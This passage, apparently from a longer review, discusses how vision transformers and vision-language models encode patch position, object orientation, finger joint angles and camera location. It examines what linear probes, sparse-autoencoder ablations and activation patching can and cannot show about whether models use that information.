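where the bar denotes the complex conjugate. Only the offset $n-m$ remains. With $\theta = 0.1$ radians, columns 9 and 5 give a relative rotation of 0.4, and so do columns 12 and 8. In the usual version, half of the pairs rotate with the column and half with the row, at various speeds. The values aren't rotated, so position affects only how much each patch takes from each of the others. The network repeats the rotation in every block.

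### A measure without a probe

Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, compared the effects of absolute and rotary position embeddings inside trained networks. They studied four networks with each type and one with both. Each network has 12 blocks and divides an image into a 14×14 grid of patches.

Their main measure is the similarity-distance correlation, which Mannes (2026) had introduced a few months earlier in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*. It is the Spearman rank correlation, over all pairs of patches, between the cosine similarity of their activations, $S_{ij}$, and their negative grid distance, $-D_{ij}$, where $D_{ij} = |r_i - r_j| + |c_i - c_j|$. It is close to 1 if nearer patches consistently have more similar activations, and close to 0 if similarity is unrelated to distance. The researcher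 doesn't have to fit weights or predict position labels, and the distances follow from how the network divides the image into patches.

On ordinary images, the correlation between similarity and grid distance is hard to interpret. Mannes measured 0.57 to 0.64 in untrained networks with no position signal, largely because neighbouring patches of a photograph look alike. Shuffling the patches while leaving the position signal in place controls for this. The top-left slot still receives the embedding for the top-left corner, but its content comes from a random part of the image. Any remaining correlation must come from the position signal.

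With this control, the correlation fell to nearly zero in networks that Mannes had trained without embeddings. It also collapsed in networks that had embeddings but received the patches in a new random order at every training step. So the embeddings produce a spatial code only if each one stays tied to the same place during training.

The measure also detects whether the vectors are arranged like a map, which an ordinary probe misses. When Mannes and colleagues permuted the added vectors among the 196 slots, a linear probe could still identify the exact slot of practically every patch, because each slot still had its own fixed vector. But the correlation fell to about 0.01, because neighbouring slots no longer had similar vectors.

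Regression on the coordinates has much the same weakness. If the 196 vectors are distinct enough, a linear readout can fit almost any number assigned to each slot, and it will still work on new images because they have the same slots. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure this kind of memorisation. One remedy is to test the readout at positions that were not used to fit it. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) did this with DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, on microscope images of materials, which have no natural top or bottom. It fitted linear readouts of left-right and up-down position on about 2.5% of the patches and tested them on the rest. $R^2$ was consistently 0.8 or above, and holding out whole vertical or horizontal regions made little difference. A readout that had only memorised individual slots would fail this test, so passing it is better evidence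 of a continuous coordinate than near-perfect accuracy on familiar positions.

### Absolute embeddings and the coordinate features

In the networks with absolute embeddings, the spatial structure is present from the start. In the main network, a supervised ImageNet classifier, the correlation reached 93% of its peak by the third block. Mannes and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 features at that block. For each of the 196 positions, they picked the feature most specific to its row and the one most specific to its column. Many positions shared a feature, so they ended up with only 20 distinct features (18 to 24 in the other three networks).

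Of the ten row features, nine each cover a band of one or two adjacent rows, and together they tile the image from top to bottom. The column features do the same from left to right. A given feature responds in the same band whether the photograph shows cockatoos, a golf cart or a volcano, and the band stays where it is when the patches are shuffled. As with the curve detectors, the number of bands may partly reflect how an autoencoder cuts up a continuous variable. The bands are too coarse to account for exact position on their own. If each feature were on inside its band and off outside, nine row bands and nine column bands could distinguish at most 81 of the 196 positions. Reading out the exact position must also depend on how strongly the features respond, or on something outside this set.

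Mannes and colleagues then set all 20 features to zero and trained a new probe on the result. It identified the exact position of 22.9% of patches, compared with 99.7% for the autoencoder's unedited reconstruction and 99.1% after zeroing 20 random features. Because most random features are inactive most of the time, they are a weak control, so the researchers also tested sets that matched the position features in how often and how strongly they respond. Zeroing these also left the probe's accuracy at the level of the unedited reconstruction. After the 20 position features were zeroed, position didn't return in any later block, because nothing adds it again.

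Rows and columns are largely separate. When Mannes and colleagues zeroed only the row features, the readout of the row got much worse while $R^2$ for the column stayed at 0.92 or above, and the reverse held for the column features. This table shows $R^2$ for each coordinate before and after they removed its own features:

| Network | Row before | Row after | Column before | Column after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
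| Supervised | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| DINO | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| AugReg | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| SAM | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.27 |

The supervised network retains much position information. On a grid of 14 rows, always guessing the middle row gives a root-mean-square error of about 4.0 rows. A row $R^2$ of 0.51 corresponds to an error of about 2.8 rows, and a column $R^2$ of 0.71 to about 2.2 columns. The original readouts had errors of about 0.4.

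A larger problem is that these figures describe the autoencoder's reconstruction, not the network's own activation. The difference between the two is the reconstruction error, which is never zero. When Mannes and colleagues zeroed the features but added this error back, the probe again identified between 57% and 93% of exact positions, depending on the network. So the drop to 22.9% greatly overstates how much of the decodable position lies in the 20 features. The similarity-distance correlation stayed low, at 0.07 to 0.25, which suggests that the features carry most of the map-like arrangement. The remaining position information may be faint differences between slots that are still enough for a linear classifier.

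### Whether the classifier uses the features

The most informative experiment swapped features between patches without changing the pixels. Mannes and colleagues again added back the reconstruction error, so that only the chosen features changed. In the first version, each patch received the features of the patch at the same position in another image. These features still encoded the correct position, and ImageNet accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points. In the second version, each patch received the features of a different patch in the same image, so that they encoded a false position. Accuracy was lower than in the first version by 24.8 points in the supervised network, 24.2 in AugReg and 31.4 in SAM (DINO has no classifier to test). In one example, the prediction changed from a coffee pot to a water jug.

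False positions also reduced accuracy more than missing ones. In the supervised network, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 61.5% when the features were zeroed and to 56.0% when they were scrambled. In SAM, it fell from 81.0% to 65.2% and 49.3%, respectively.

AugReg gives the clearest evidence that a network may not use all the position information a probe can decode. After the scrambling, a probe could still identify the true position of 90% of patches from the rest of the activation, but accuracy had fallen by about 25 percentage points. Later blocks evidently rely much more on these few features than on the position information the probe can find elsewhere. This satisfies Harding's condition that the system uses the information, and the evidence is more direct than the evidence from weights was for curves. The researchers chose the features only by where on the grid they respond, so the selection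 did not depend on their effect on accuracy.

The network learns to depend on position embeddings during training. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points when Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained without them, but zeroing the embeddings of the finished supervised network reduced its accuracy from 81.2% to 24.9%.

Mannes also found that under heavy JPEG compression, smaller networks without a stable position signal lost about 66% of their accuracy, compared with 43% for those with absolute embeddings and 30% for those with rotary ones. Gradually weakening the absolute embeddings made the spatial structure disappear as the accuracy losses grew. This evidence is only suggestive, since a network may also do worse because it never encountered weakened embeddings in training.

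### Rotary embeddings and reconstruction in later blocks

The autoencoder method doesn't work well on rotary networks. Just passing activations through the autoencoder raised the similarity-distance correlation by up to 0.21, and the search found no features nearly as specific to a row or column as before. Mannes and colleagues therefore edited the rotations instead. Setting a rotation to zero degrees removes its position signal exactly. One can do this for rows or columns alone, and in any block or attention head (one of several attention operations run in parallel within a block).

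With all rotations off, the correlation was below 0.02 and probes for row and column were at chance. With only the row rotations off, the row probe's accuracy in the main rotary network fell from 65.5% to 7.8%, where chance is 7.1%, while the column probe's stayed at about 63%. Turning off only the column rotations mainly lowered the column probe's accuracy. The two effects were less separate in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, where turning off the row rotations also lowered the column probe's accuracy by 7 points.

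Removing a random set of rotations of the same size left both probes at around 41% in the main network, but lowered the similarity-distance correlation more than removing either axis did. The correlation therefore shows whether activations are arranged like the grid, and is a poor guide to how much position information they contain.

The rotations supply only offsets between patches, but a probe can still recover a patch's absolute row, apparently because of the edge of the image. By the fifth block, probes for row and column were 95% to 100% accurate on patches at the border and only 14% to 56% accurate in the middle. A patch in the first column has no neighbour to its left, so a head that draws mainly on the patch one step to the left gives it a different activation. Later blocks can then spread this difference inwards. The border plays a similar role in the convolutional networks of Islam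 and colleagues, but through padding.

A second candidate is the few extra vectors that transformers usually have that belong to no patch, such as the one used for classification. Rotary networks don't rotate these vectors. When Mannes and colleagues blocked attention from the patches to them, accuracy at the border was still 72% to 91%. But in DINOv3 the blocking reduced the similarity-distance correlation at that depth from 0.95 to 0.19, so the wider arrangement in that network depends heavily on the extra vectors.

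Because the rotations recur in every block, position can also return after an early loss. Mannes and colleagues switched all rotations off in the first six blocks and on again in the last six. They scored the result as

$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{floor}}{\text{intact} - \text{floor}},$$

where the floor is the correlation with every rotation off. By the last block, the four networks had regained 50% to 71% of the lost structure. When only one axis had been missing, the probe for that axis regained less, between 21% and 47%. The timing varies between networks. In the main one, the last six blocks alone produced more structure than the first six alone (0.71 against 0.48), whereas in DINOv3 the first six produced more (0.85 against 0.50). "Rebuilding" may suggest a special repair process, but these blocks apply the same rotations whether or not anything was missing.

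Much of the recovery depends on particular heads, most of which restore mainly one axis. In the main network, leaving head 6's rotations off in the later blocks lowered the row probe's score by 5.2 points and the column probe's by 0.1. After the early loss, the head that restored the most structure was also the most important for classification in all three networks tested. Turning off its rotations lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points, but turning off those of the next most important heads lowered it nearly as much, and in an intact network the top head's effect was only about 1 point or less. The evidence that classification needs the rotations as a whole is much stronger, since removing all of them reduced accuracy in the main network from 84.6% to 38.8%.

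Probe results can also be misleading for the network with both kinds of embedding. Turning off its rotations raised the accuracy of decoding a patch's exact position from 85.1% to 88.6%, but lowered classification accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%. The added vectors supplied plenty of position information, but it didn't replace what the rotations contribute to attention.

### Position in the final activations

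How deep into the network position remains readable depends on the training as well as the embedding. In the supervised network, the exact-position probe's accuracy fell from 100% early on to 8.1% at the last block, while in SAM it was still 91.3%. This is a strict measure, since a prediction one patch off counts as wrong. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found that exact position in DINOv2 could be decoded until about the eighth layer, after which accuracy dropped sharply and the vectors that encode position flattened into a two-dimensional sheet. The paper compares this to a change from brain cells that each respond to one place to a code with one axis for horizontal position and one for vertical. Such a coarser, continuous code would explain why Pawlowsky and colleagues could still read both coordinates from the final output. They also found that position information in individual channels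 fades with depth in DINOv2 but grows in DINOv3, as one would expect if DINOv2 receives position once and DINOv3 receives it in every block.

Position information in a network's output can interfere with matching images by content. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) used DINOv3 to match corresponding parts of different photographs and found that patches on the left of one image tended to match patches on the left of another, whatever they showed. To remove this tendency without position labels, they fed the network an image of pure noise, found the main directions in which its patch activations varied, and removed those directions from the activations of real images. This improved matching by up to 6.6 points. *Franca* (2025) describes a version with labels, which fits a linear readout of the patch coordinates and subtracts the directions that the readout uses.

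Cuttano and colleagues saw much less of this bias in DINOv2, although probes easily recover position from its activations. These results are compatible, because a probe can detect a faint signal that hardly affects the overall similarity of two activations. Cuttano and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from a part of DINOv3's training that stabilises the similarities between patches. DINOv3's rotary embedding could also be the cause, and comparing the two encoders can't separate these explanations because the encoders differ in both respects.

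### Given position and inferred position

Patch position is unusually easy to read out because the designers supply it. Each slot receives the same position signal in every image, so a successful readout mainly shows that the network has preserved its input. Rotary networks are a partial exception, because they have to compute absolute position from the offsets between patches and the edge of the image. In both cases, a slot's position is the same for every photograph and doesn't depend on recognising anything.

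This also limits what the experiments can show about misrepresentation, Harding's third condition. A network with absolute embeddings doesn't start out with a wrong position for a patch, so experimenters have no natural mistake to correct. The scrambling experiment creates false positions and shows that they harm classification. But the output is the name of an object, so experimenters can't check whether it moves by the same amount as the internal coordinate.

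Finding an object's position is a different problem from finding a patch's position, because an object such as a cup can be anywhere in a photograph. The network has to recognise which patches show the cup and combine that with where those patches are. Even if it recognises the right patches and has accurate coordinates for all 196 patches, it can still misplace the cup by combining this information incorrectly.

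## Object orientation and joint angles that models encode but fail to report

A network that represents the angle of an object in a photograph has to infer it from the pixels. A vision-language model passes the activations of an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions in text, so one can compare a probe's readout with the model's own answer. The model's answers about angles are often poor. One explanation, which Gopinath and colleagues attribute to Tong and colleagues and to Nichols and colleagues, is that the problem lies in the encoders. Developers train encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP to match images with their captions, which rarely mention angles.

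### Accurate probes and poor answers

Gopinath and colleagues tested this explanation on four models. LLaVA-OneVision uses a SigLIP encoder, LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6 use CLIP, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B has its own vision transformer. For LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen, the team used sets of 180 pictures from six rotated photographs and three scenes in which only an object, such as a koala, turned. For the two older LLaVA models, they pasted a round cut-out of a dog, a lizard or a train onto a background and turned it through 360°, at three sizes. They fitted a separate sine-and-cosine probe to each set.

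The average error on held-out pictures was at most 2.31° for LLaVA-OneVision, 2.85° for Qwen and 2.08° for the CLIP encoders. The full models' answers were far less accurate. For the 180 dog pictures, LLaVA-OneVision answered 90° in 149 cases and Qwen in 142. LLaVA 1.5 gave 58 usable answers for 72 pictures with a pasted-in object. Only 3 were within 5° of the truth, and 16 (28%) were within 45°, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

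Gopinath and colleagues conclude that the encoders don't cause the failure. The encoders clearly preserve information about the angle, since their activations differ measurably from one angle to the next. But to answer questions about any object, a language model needs a code for orientation that different objects share, and this experiment can't show whether the encoders provide one.

### Interpolating between copies of one picture

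Suppose the dog at 41° is in the test set, and the dogs at 40° and 42° are in the fitting set. About two thirds of the test pictures have both neighbours in the fitting set. Because the regression has far more weights than examples, it can reproduce its fitting targets almost exactly, with sine outputs of about 0.6428 at 40° and 0.6691 at 42°.

A turn of 1° changes the activation very little, so the activation at 41° lies almost halfway between those at 40° and 42°. A linear readout of the halfway point gives the average of the sines at those two angles, which is 0.6560. The true sine of 41° is 0.6561. The cosine comes out at 0.7546 instead of 0.7547, and the recovered angle is 41°.

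Interpolating between nearby angles works whatever the activations mean. For example, one number in the activation might rise and fall ten times during a full turn, perhaps because patches of fur keep crossing the boundaries between image patches. Averaging its values at 40° and 42° misses its value at 41° by at most 1.5% of its amplitude, because $1 - \cos 10° = 0.015$. If the fitting angles have a 30° gap, averaging the values at its two ends can miss the value in the middle by 187% of the amplitude. Holding out a whole arc is a much harder test than holding out scattered angles.

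A network could pass even that test for every picture without a general code for angle. Let the activation of a dog at angle $\theta$ be $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, 0, 0)$, and let the activation of a train at the same angle be $(0, 0, \cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A regression fitted to the dog uses the first two numbers and gets every dog angle right. Both numbers are zero for a train, so the readout has no direction. A regression fitted to both objects also works for trains, but it still fails on a lizard whose angle is encoded in a third pair of numbers.

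*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) makes a more general version of this argument. With enough features, even a random nonlinear network allows a linear readout of almost any quantity that varies smoothly with the input. In a simulation with two known variables, a random network about 100 units wide reached an $R^2$ close to 1. The paper also reports probing DINOv3 for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. The correlation between readout and true position averaged 0.91 on new scenes in the same visual style, but fell to 0.65 when the same probe was applied to a second style with the same layouts. So the two styles share part of the code for position, but a test within one style would have overstated how general the probe was.

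Two of Gopinath's results suggest that the probes were specific to each picture. Shrinking the dog cut-out from 272 pixels across to 18 reduced the error with LLaVA 1.5 from 1.41° to 0.67°. At 18 pixels, little of the dog is recognisable, and a 1° turn moves the rim by about a sixth of a pixel. A probe can presumably use such small changes only because nothing else in the pictures varies.

For probes fitted with a still background, rotating the background raised the error to between 60° and 97°, whether or not the cut-out rotated with it (chance is 90°). Gopinath and colleagues infer that the encoding of the object's angle depends on the background being upright. The probe may be at fault instead. Through attention, the activations of background patches also shift slightly as the dog turns, and the regression can put weight on those shifts. Rotating the background changes the same activations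 far more, and the probe's training data had no examples that would have taught it to ignore this.

Probes fitted on pictures in which both the cut-out and the background turned also worked on other striped backgrounds, with errors below 4°. This is the closest the paper comes to a transfer test, but the object stayed the same. Gopinath and colleagues report no test on a new object or on a range of angles left out of the fitting, and they don't compare the encoders with raw pixels or an untrained network. Raw pixels might do nearly as well, since they also change smoothly as a picture turns. The researchers show that the errors are roughly Gaussian and take this as a sign of a well-behaved signal. But each test on the 180-picture sets produced only 36 errors, and interpolation could also produce bell-shaped errors.

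### How widely the angle is spread

Gopinath and colleagues also asked how many of the numbers in an activation carry the angle. They took the activation of the picture turned by 9° as an anchor and copied its values, a few at a time, into the activations of pictures at other angles. After each step they recorded how far the probe's readout had moved towards 9°. They chose the values to copy by the size of their regression weights, by how much they differed between the two pictures, or at random as a control. Choosing by weight moved the readout fastest, but it still took a great many replacements:

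| Model | Values replaced before the readout reached the anchor | Share of the activation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | at least 540,000 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | at least 128,000 | 15–26%, depending on image size |
| LLaVA 1.5 | at least 20,000 | 3% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | at least 16,000 | 0.5–0.9%, depending on image size |

Gopinath and colleagues suggest that this spread may be why the language models can't use the angle. But the spread partly reflects the choice of probe. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights. If 100 numbers carry the same signal, a weight of 1 on one of them adds 1 to the penalty, while a weight of 0.01 on each adds only 0.01 in total. The regression will therefore use all 100 even if one would do. The sparser probe of Andrearczyk and colleagues needed only about 40 dimensions to read an object's size. Gopinath and colleagues also didn't pass the edited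 activations on to the language model, so copying values showed how the probe reads the angle, but not how the rest of the model would.

### New objects and the full circle

In *Orientation Bias and Abstraction in Working Memory*, Bauer, Yizhar and Spitzer (2025) looked for an orientation code shared across objects. They showed rotated pictures of everyday objects to eight vision models, including AlexNet, VGG19 and two vision transformers. They measured how dissimilar the activations were for each pair of orientations, without fitting probes, and correlated the results with two templates. An upright object and the same object upside down count as identical in the 180° template and as different as possible in the 360° template.

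For a single object, the early and middle layers matched the 180° template, and only the last layers showed a weak match to the 360° one. Between different objects, the match to the 180° template was much weaker, and there was no significant match to the 360° template. So the representation shared across objects reflected the tilt of an axis more than which end was up. In a memory task, 40 people reported orientation over the full 360°, and their reports generalised across objects.

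This is compatible with the small probe errors, because comparing whole activations mainly detects what is prominent in them, while a probe can pick out a faint direction. Bauer and colleagues also tested other, mostly older networks. But their distinction reveals a gap in the sets of 180 pictures, which cover only half the circle in 1° steps. No set includes both a picture and its upside-down version, so a code that confuses the two could still have given errors below 3°. Only the pasted cut-outs tested the full circle.

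Three studies from 2026 tested probes on material they were not trained on. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated handwritten characters by one of nine angles from 10° to 90° and trained linear classifiers to identify the angle from the activations for the original and rotated characters. On scripts outside the training set, accuracy ranged from 78% for SigLIP to 93% for DINOv2, where chance is 11%. This is better evidence of a shared code than Gopinath's, at least for line drawings. However, accuracy was almost perfect at 90°, the only rotation that needs no resampling of pixels, so some of the signal may come from the texture of the redrawn strokes. The 90° rotation may also be easier to identify because it is at the end of the range and has only one neighbouring angle to be confused with.

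*Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) used probes on PixArt-α, an image generator, to measure the direction from which a camera views a scene. On new scenes, it reports an average error of 4.6° from an inner layer and 28.9° from the network's input. Gopinath's experiment did not compare the same probe before and after processing in this way.

*Rotated, but How Far?* used product photographs of 73 objects turning about their vertical axis. This rotation is harder to judge than that of a flat picture because new sides come into view. The probes compared two views of an object that was not in their fitting data. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, they scored about 98 at detecting whether the object had turned, 28 to 30 at judging whether the turn was small, medium or large, and 15 to 20 at naming the angle. So a probe that reads angles precisely from familiar pictures may not do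 so for new objects.

The models' answers again clustered on a few angles. Three open models answered 0°, 90° or 180° in 91.8% to 100% of cases, and in at least 97.5% of cases without the images. The answers therefore come largely from the language model's prior over angles. GPT-5.4 did better, but it sorted only 53% of turns into the correct range out of three, compared with 89% for people and 33% for chance.

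The study then probed the last activation before the answer. The model's output layer is also a linear readout of this activation, so the probe and the model's answer can be compared directly. On the three ranges, the probe beat the model's answer by 17 to 19 points. On exact angles, the two differed by at most 1.4 points. The activation therefore contains some coarse information about the turn that the output layer fails to use, but little unused information about the exact angle.

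### Finger joints and head pose

Shkolnikov (2026) measured a similar gap for the joints of the human hand, with a design that leaves much less room for memorising. The probes predicted how far each of the five fingers bends, averaged over its joints, from 6,400 photographs, and Shkolnikov tested them on another 1,600. Averaging the activations over the whole image left about 1,000 numbers per picture, so here the examples outnumber the features. The regression also had to pass through a bottleneck. After fitting ridge weights $W$, Shkolnikov kept only the few largest components of their singular value decomposition,

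$$W \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad 3 \le r \le 8,$$

so that at the lowest setting the five predictions depend on only three directions in activation space.

The best probe, on the encoder SigLIP 2, had an average error of 6.14°. The best text answers, from Qwen2.5-VL-3B with three worked examples in the prompt, were off by 20.0°, or 3.3 times as much. Those results come from different models, but within Qwen the text error was still 2.7 times the probe's error of 7.28°.

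Even that ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how much the angles vary. Shkolnikov gives a standard deviation of 4.9° for the thumb and 13° to 16° for the other fingers. If the angles are roughly normally distributed, always guessing each finger's average would give an error of about 10°. The text answers, with an error of about 20°, were therefore about twice as bad as a guess that ignores the picture. Learning typical values alone could reduce the error from 20° to 10°, so the probe's improvement over that guess is only from about 10° to 6°. Its $R^2$ of 0.56 also suggests a useful but incomplete readout.

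Asking Qwen to reason step by step raised the error to 139.3°. Shkolnikov attributes this to invented values that no finger could reach. A difference in convention could also explain it, because a straight finger has a bend of 0° but an angle of 180° between its bones.

Shkolnikov next fine-tuned two models on 2,000 labelled photographs with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The error in the text answers fell to 6.51° for Gemma 3 4B and 7.45° for Qwen, close to the 6.59° and 7.28° of the probes on the original models. These errors are well below 10°, so the models had learned to use the picture and not only the typical values. $R^2$ recovered less, reaching 0.40 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen, compared with 0.51 and 0.44 for the probes. This is probably because 6% to 9% of the text answers were still off by more than 20°, and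 $R^2$ uses squared errors, which give large misses more weight.

In the original Gemma, the readout's $R^2$ fell from 0.51 at the first layer of the language model to 0.18 at the last. After fine-tuning, it fell from 0.53 to 0.28. Fine-tuning therefore helped the later layers keep information they would otherwise have lost. The result also shows that a language model can learn to report a signal spread over many features. Because fine-tuning creates new computation, the improvement shows that the original activations contained enough information to learn from, but not that the original model was using it.

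Head pose is the stricter test because Shkolnikov fitted the probes on 16 people and tested them on 4 others. With DINOv3, $R^2$ was 0.95 for pitch (nodding), 0.71 for yaw (turning left or right) and 0.17 for roll (tilting towards a shoulder). For a face seen from the front, roll is a rotation within the picture, the same kind of angle that Gopinath's probes predicted to within 3° for familiar photographs. Averaging the patches over the image explains some of the difference. Replacing the average with a learned weighting raised DINOv2's $R^2$ for roll from 0.05 to 0.78. That figure is somewhat optimistic because Shkolnikov used the test people to decide when to stop training. Four people are also a small sample.

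Shkolnikov also ran controls with shuffled angles, random numbers in place of activations, and raw pixels, all of which gave deeply negative $R^2$. The pixel control is less convincing than it looks, because a deeply negative score is a sign of overfitting, which is likely with about 150,000 pixel values and 6,400 pictures. With a strong enough penalty, a useless readout would predict roughly the mean, for an $R^2$ near zero. A fairer control would first compress the pixels to 1,000 numbers. A more useful comparison, between training methods, shows that architecture alone can't account for the better readouts. DeiT3, a transformer of the same size trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, reached 0.38 on the hand task, compared with 0.56 for DINOv3.

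### Equal accuracy from different activations

Five encoders performed almost identically on hands, with $R^2$ between 0.547 and 0.559. This might suggest that they had all arrived at the same code for joint angles. Shkolnikov tested the idea with centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly two networks arrange the same set of images. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activations with their means subtracted, the linear version is

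$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It equals 1 if the arrangements are the same up to rotation and scale. SigLIP 2 and CLIP scored only 0.41, although their readouts were equally accurate. DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored 0.88, yet differed more in accuracy. Over 28 pairs of encoders, similarity and the difference in accuracy were practically uncorrelated (0.03), although so few overlapping pairs could hide a moderate relationship.

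Shkolnikov calls this functional convergence and also offers a plainer explanation. The five joint angles need at most five directions out of about 1,000, and many different arrangements have room for them. Kutluozen and colleagues measure how much of an activation such a readout may involve by reversing the regression to predict the activations from the known variables. In DINOv3, the 12 positions in their scenes explained only 18% of the variance in the image-level activation, although probes could read those positions with an $R^2$ of 0.88. Two networks can therefore support the same readout and differ in almost everything else, so accurate probes on both are no evidence that they share a code or that either organises its activations around the angles.

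### Moving the dots in a chart

Charts allow a more direct test of whether a model uses what it encodes, because a question about a dot has an exact answer that the model can state. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) studied LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 on scatter plots whose dots lie at whole-number coordinates. They ran a model on two plots that differed slightly, such as in the location of a dot. At one layer of the encoder, they copied the activations of the patches covering the dots from the first run into the second. If the model then gave the correct answer for the first plot, its answer depended on information in those patches.

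Copying only the dot patches always changed the answer at the very start of the encoder, but there it amounts to swapping the pixels, so the later layers are more informative. With depth, copying the dot patches changed the answer less and less often, while copying all the other patches stayed as effective or became more so. Copying the whole layer worked better than either. Information about the dots therefore spreads to other patches, and the answer comes to depend on both the dot patches and the others.

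Linear probes read the coordinates with 100% accuracy from the encoders of all three models. The test used combinations of $x$ and $y$ that were absent from the fitting data, so the probes couldn't have memorised whole positions. But they chose among only eight values for each axis, and testing whether the readout is continuous would have required a dot at an intermediate position such as 3.5. In the language model, probe accuracy fell sharply for LLaVA-OneVision, never reached the encoder's level in LLaMA-3.2 and stayed fairly high in InternVL3. The models' own answers about position followed roughly the same order, with 42%, 64% and 92% correct respectively. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes a similar loss for the orientation of a bicycle 5 metres away, which was readable in the encoder but hardly at all in the language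 model.

Tartaglini and colleagues trace the main problem to the step where the encoder passes its output to the language model, and they suspect a basic limit of the architecture. The position results can be explained without such a limit, because fine-tuning on 100,000 examples raised accuracy on the position task to between 88% and 99%, and GPT-5 scored 100% without this fine-tuning.

The copying experiment shows that answers depend on the activations at the dots, which no probe could establish. It doesn't show that the answers depend on the coordinate the probe reads, because copying a patch transfers everything about it, including the dot's colour and shape, and puts it in a new place in the grid. Tartaglini and colleagues note that a successful probe may rely on features the model ignores.

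### What a gap between probe and answer shows

A gap between the angle a probe can read and the angle a model reports shows at most that the model has information it doesn't use for that answer. Even this conclusion requires a probe that works on new objects, since otherwise the probe may only be a lookup table for one picture. A model that answers wrongly may still use the angle elsewhere in the network. For example, an encoder may need the tilt of a face to recognise the person, even if the language model can't state the tilt in degrees.

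The comparison between the probe and the model is also uneven. The probe learns the researcher's units, zero point and direction from labelled examples, while the model usually has to infer them from a prompt. Qiu and colleagues also gave the two different tasks: the probe had to give an angle, but the model only had to identify whether one character was a rotated copy of another. They then fine-tuned the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on descriptions that stated what a sketch showed, such as a dog, but didn't mention rotation. The model went from recognising 12.7% of rotated sketches to recognising 81.5%, although the encoder hadn't changed. Much of the original failure therefore lay in the language model. But recognising that two sketches match doesn't require knowing the angle between them, so this improvement is weak evidence about reading out a continuous value.

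It is also hard to test whether a network uses its internal angle when the model fails to report that angle. If nearly every answer is 90°, the answers can't vary with the readout's errors, and a successful correction would be hard to distinguish from a change in the model's default guess. InternVL3's answers about position are a better first test case. One could shift its activations by two units along the probe's $x$ direction, without changing the pixels or the other readouts, and check whether the stated coordinate moves from 3 to 5.

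## The observer's position and the bearing of objects out of view

A dot's coordinates and the tilt of a face are visible in the picture, but a network has to infer the camera's position from how the surroundings look. The direction of an object that has left the view is even harder to infer, because it depends on what earlier frames showed and how the camera has moved since.

### Locating a camera in a virtual room

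Mammals have cells in and around the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, that fire when the animal is in a particular place (place cells), faces a particular direction (head-direction cells) or is near a boundary (border cells). The prevailing view is that these cells form the basis of an internal map. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (Luo, Mok and Love, 2024) examines whether networks trained only to recognise objects contain similar units, and whether linear probes can read the observer's position from them.

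In a virtual laboratory, a camera visited 289 points on a 17×17 grid inside a square enclosure 2 units wide. It took 24 pictures at each point, 15° apart, for a total of 6,936. The pictures went through two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer. Ridge regression used a network's activations for a single picture to predict the camera's two coordinates, its heading and its distance to the nearest wall.

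To compare the networks, Luo and colleagues fitted the probes on a random 30% of the locations and tested them on the others. They expressed errors relative to the width of the enclosure, so a location error of 0.05 is a tenth of a unit, slightly less than the spacing of the grid. In VGG-16, errors were lower in the middle and late layers than in the early ones, but rose again at the penultimate layer. In the transformer, the error hardly varied between layers.

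Probes on every layer beat both baselines. One baseline is a random value within the allowed range, and the other is a fixed answer, such as the centre of the room or a heading of 90°. Both ignore the picture and are easy to beat. If location error means straight-line distance, always answering with the centre gives an average error of about 0.4, and a probe could do much better using only the apparent size of the far wall.

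The test locations were also close to the fitting locations. With 30% of the grid in the fitting set, about 94% of interior points have at least one fitted point among their eight neighbours. Much of the task is therefore interpolation, as it was for the rotated pictures of Gopinath and colleagues. The heading probe was at a disadvantage because its target was a single angle instead of a sine and cosine.

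### Success without training

Luo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with random weights in all three networks. The untrained networks also beat the baselines at every layer. Untrained VGG-16 was less accurate than the trained version, but its errors were still low.

One can see how this is possible by rewriting the ridge regression formula. For a new picture $x$, the readout is

$$\hat y(x) = \bar y + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\big(a_i \cdot a(x)\big), \qquad \alpha = (AA^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}(y - \bar y),$$

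where $a_i$ is the activation for fitting picture $i$, the rows of $A$ are these activations, $y$ holds the measured values, and all activations have the fitting set's mean subtracted. The new picture enters only through its similarity to the fitting pictures. The view of a room changes gradually as the camera moves, so a network supports a readout of position as long as it gives similar pictures similar activations and different pictures different ones. Layers with random weights generally do this. Nothing in the formula requires the network to compute a position.

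Luo and colleagues find the transformer's result especially striking because transformers have little built-in preference for local structure. The formula makes the result less surprising, since similar pictures can have similar activations without that preference.

In this virtual room, the pictures and the architecture are enough to make position decodable from an untrained network. Decoding position from a trained network is therefore no evidence that it learned anything about space. It is also no evidence that the network uses position, because position can be decoded even from an untrained network, which performs no task in which it could use it.

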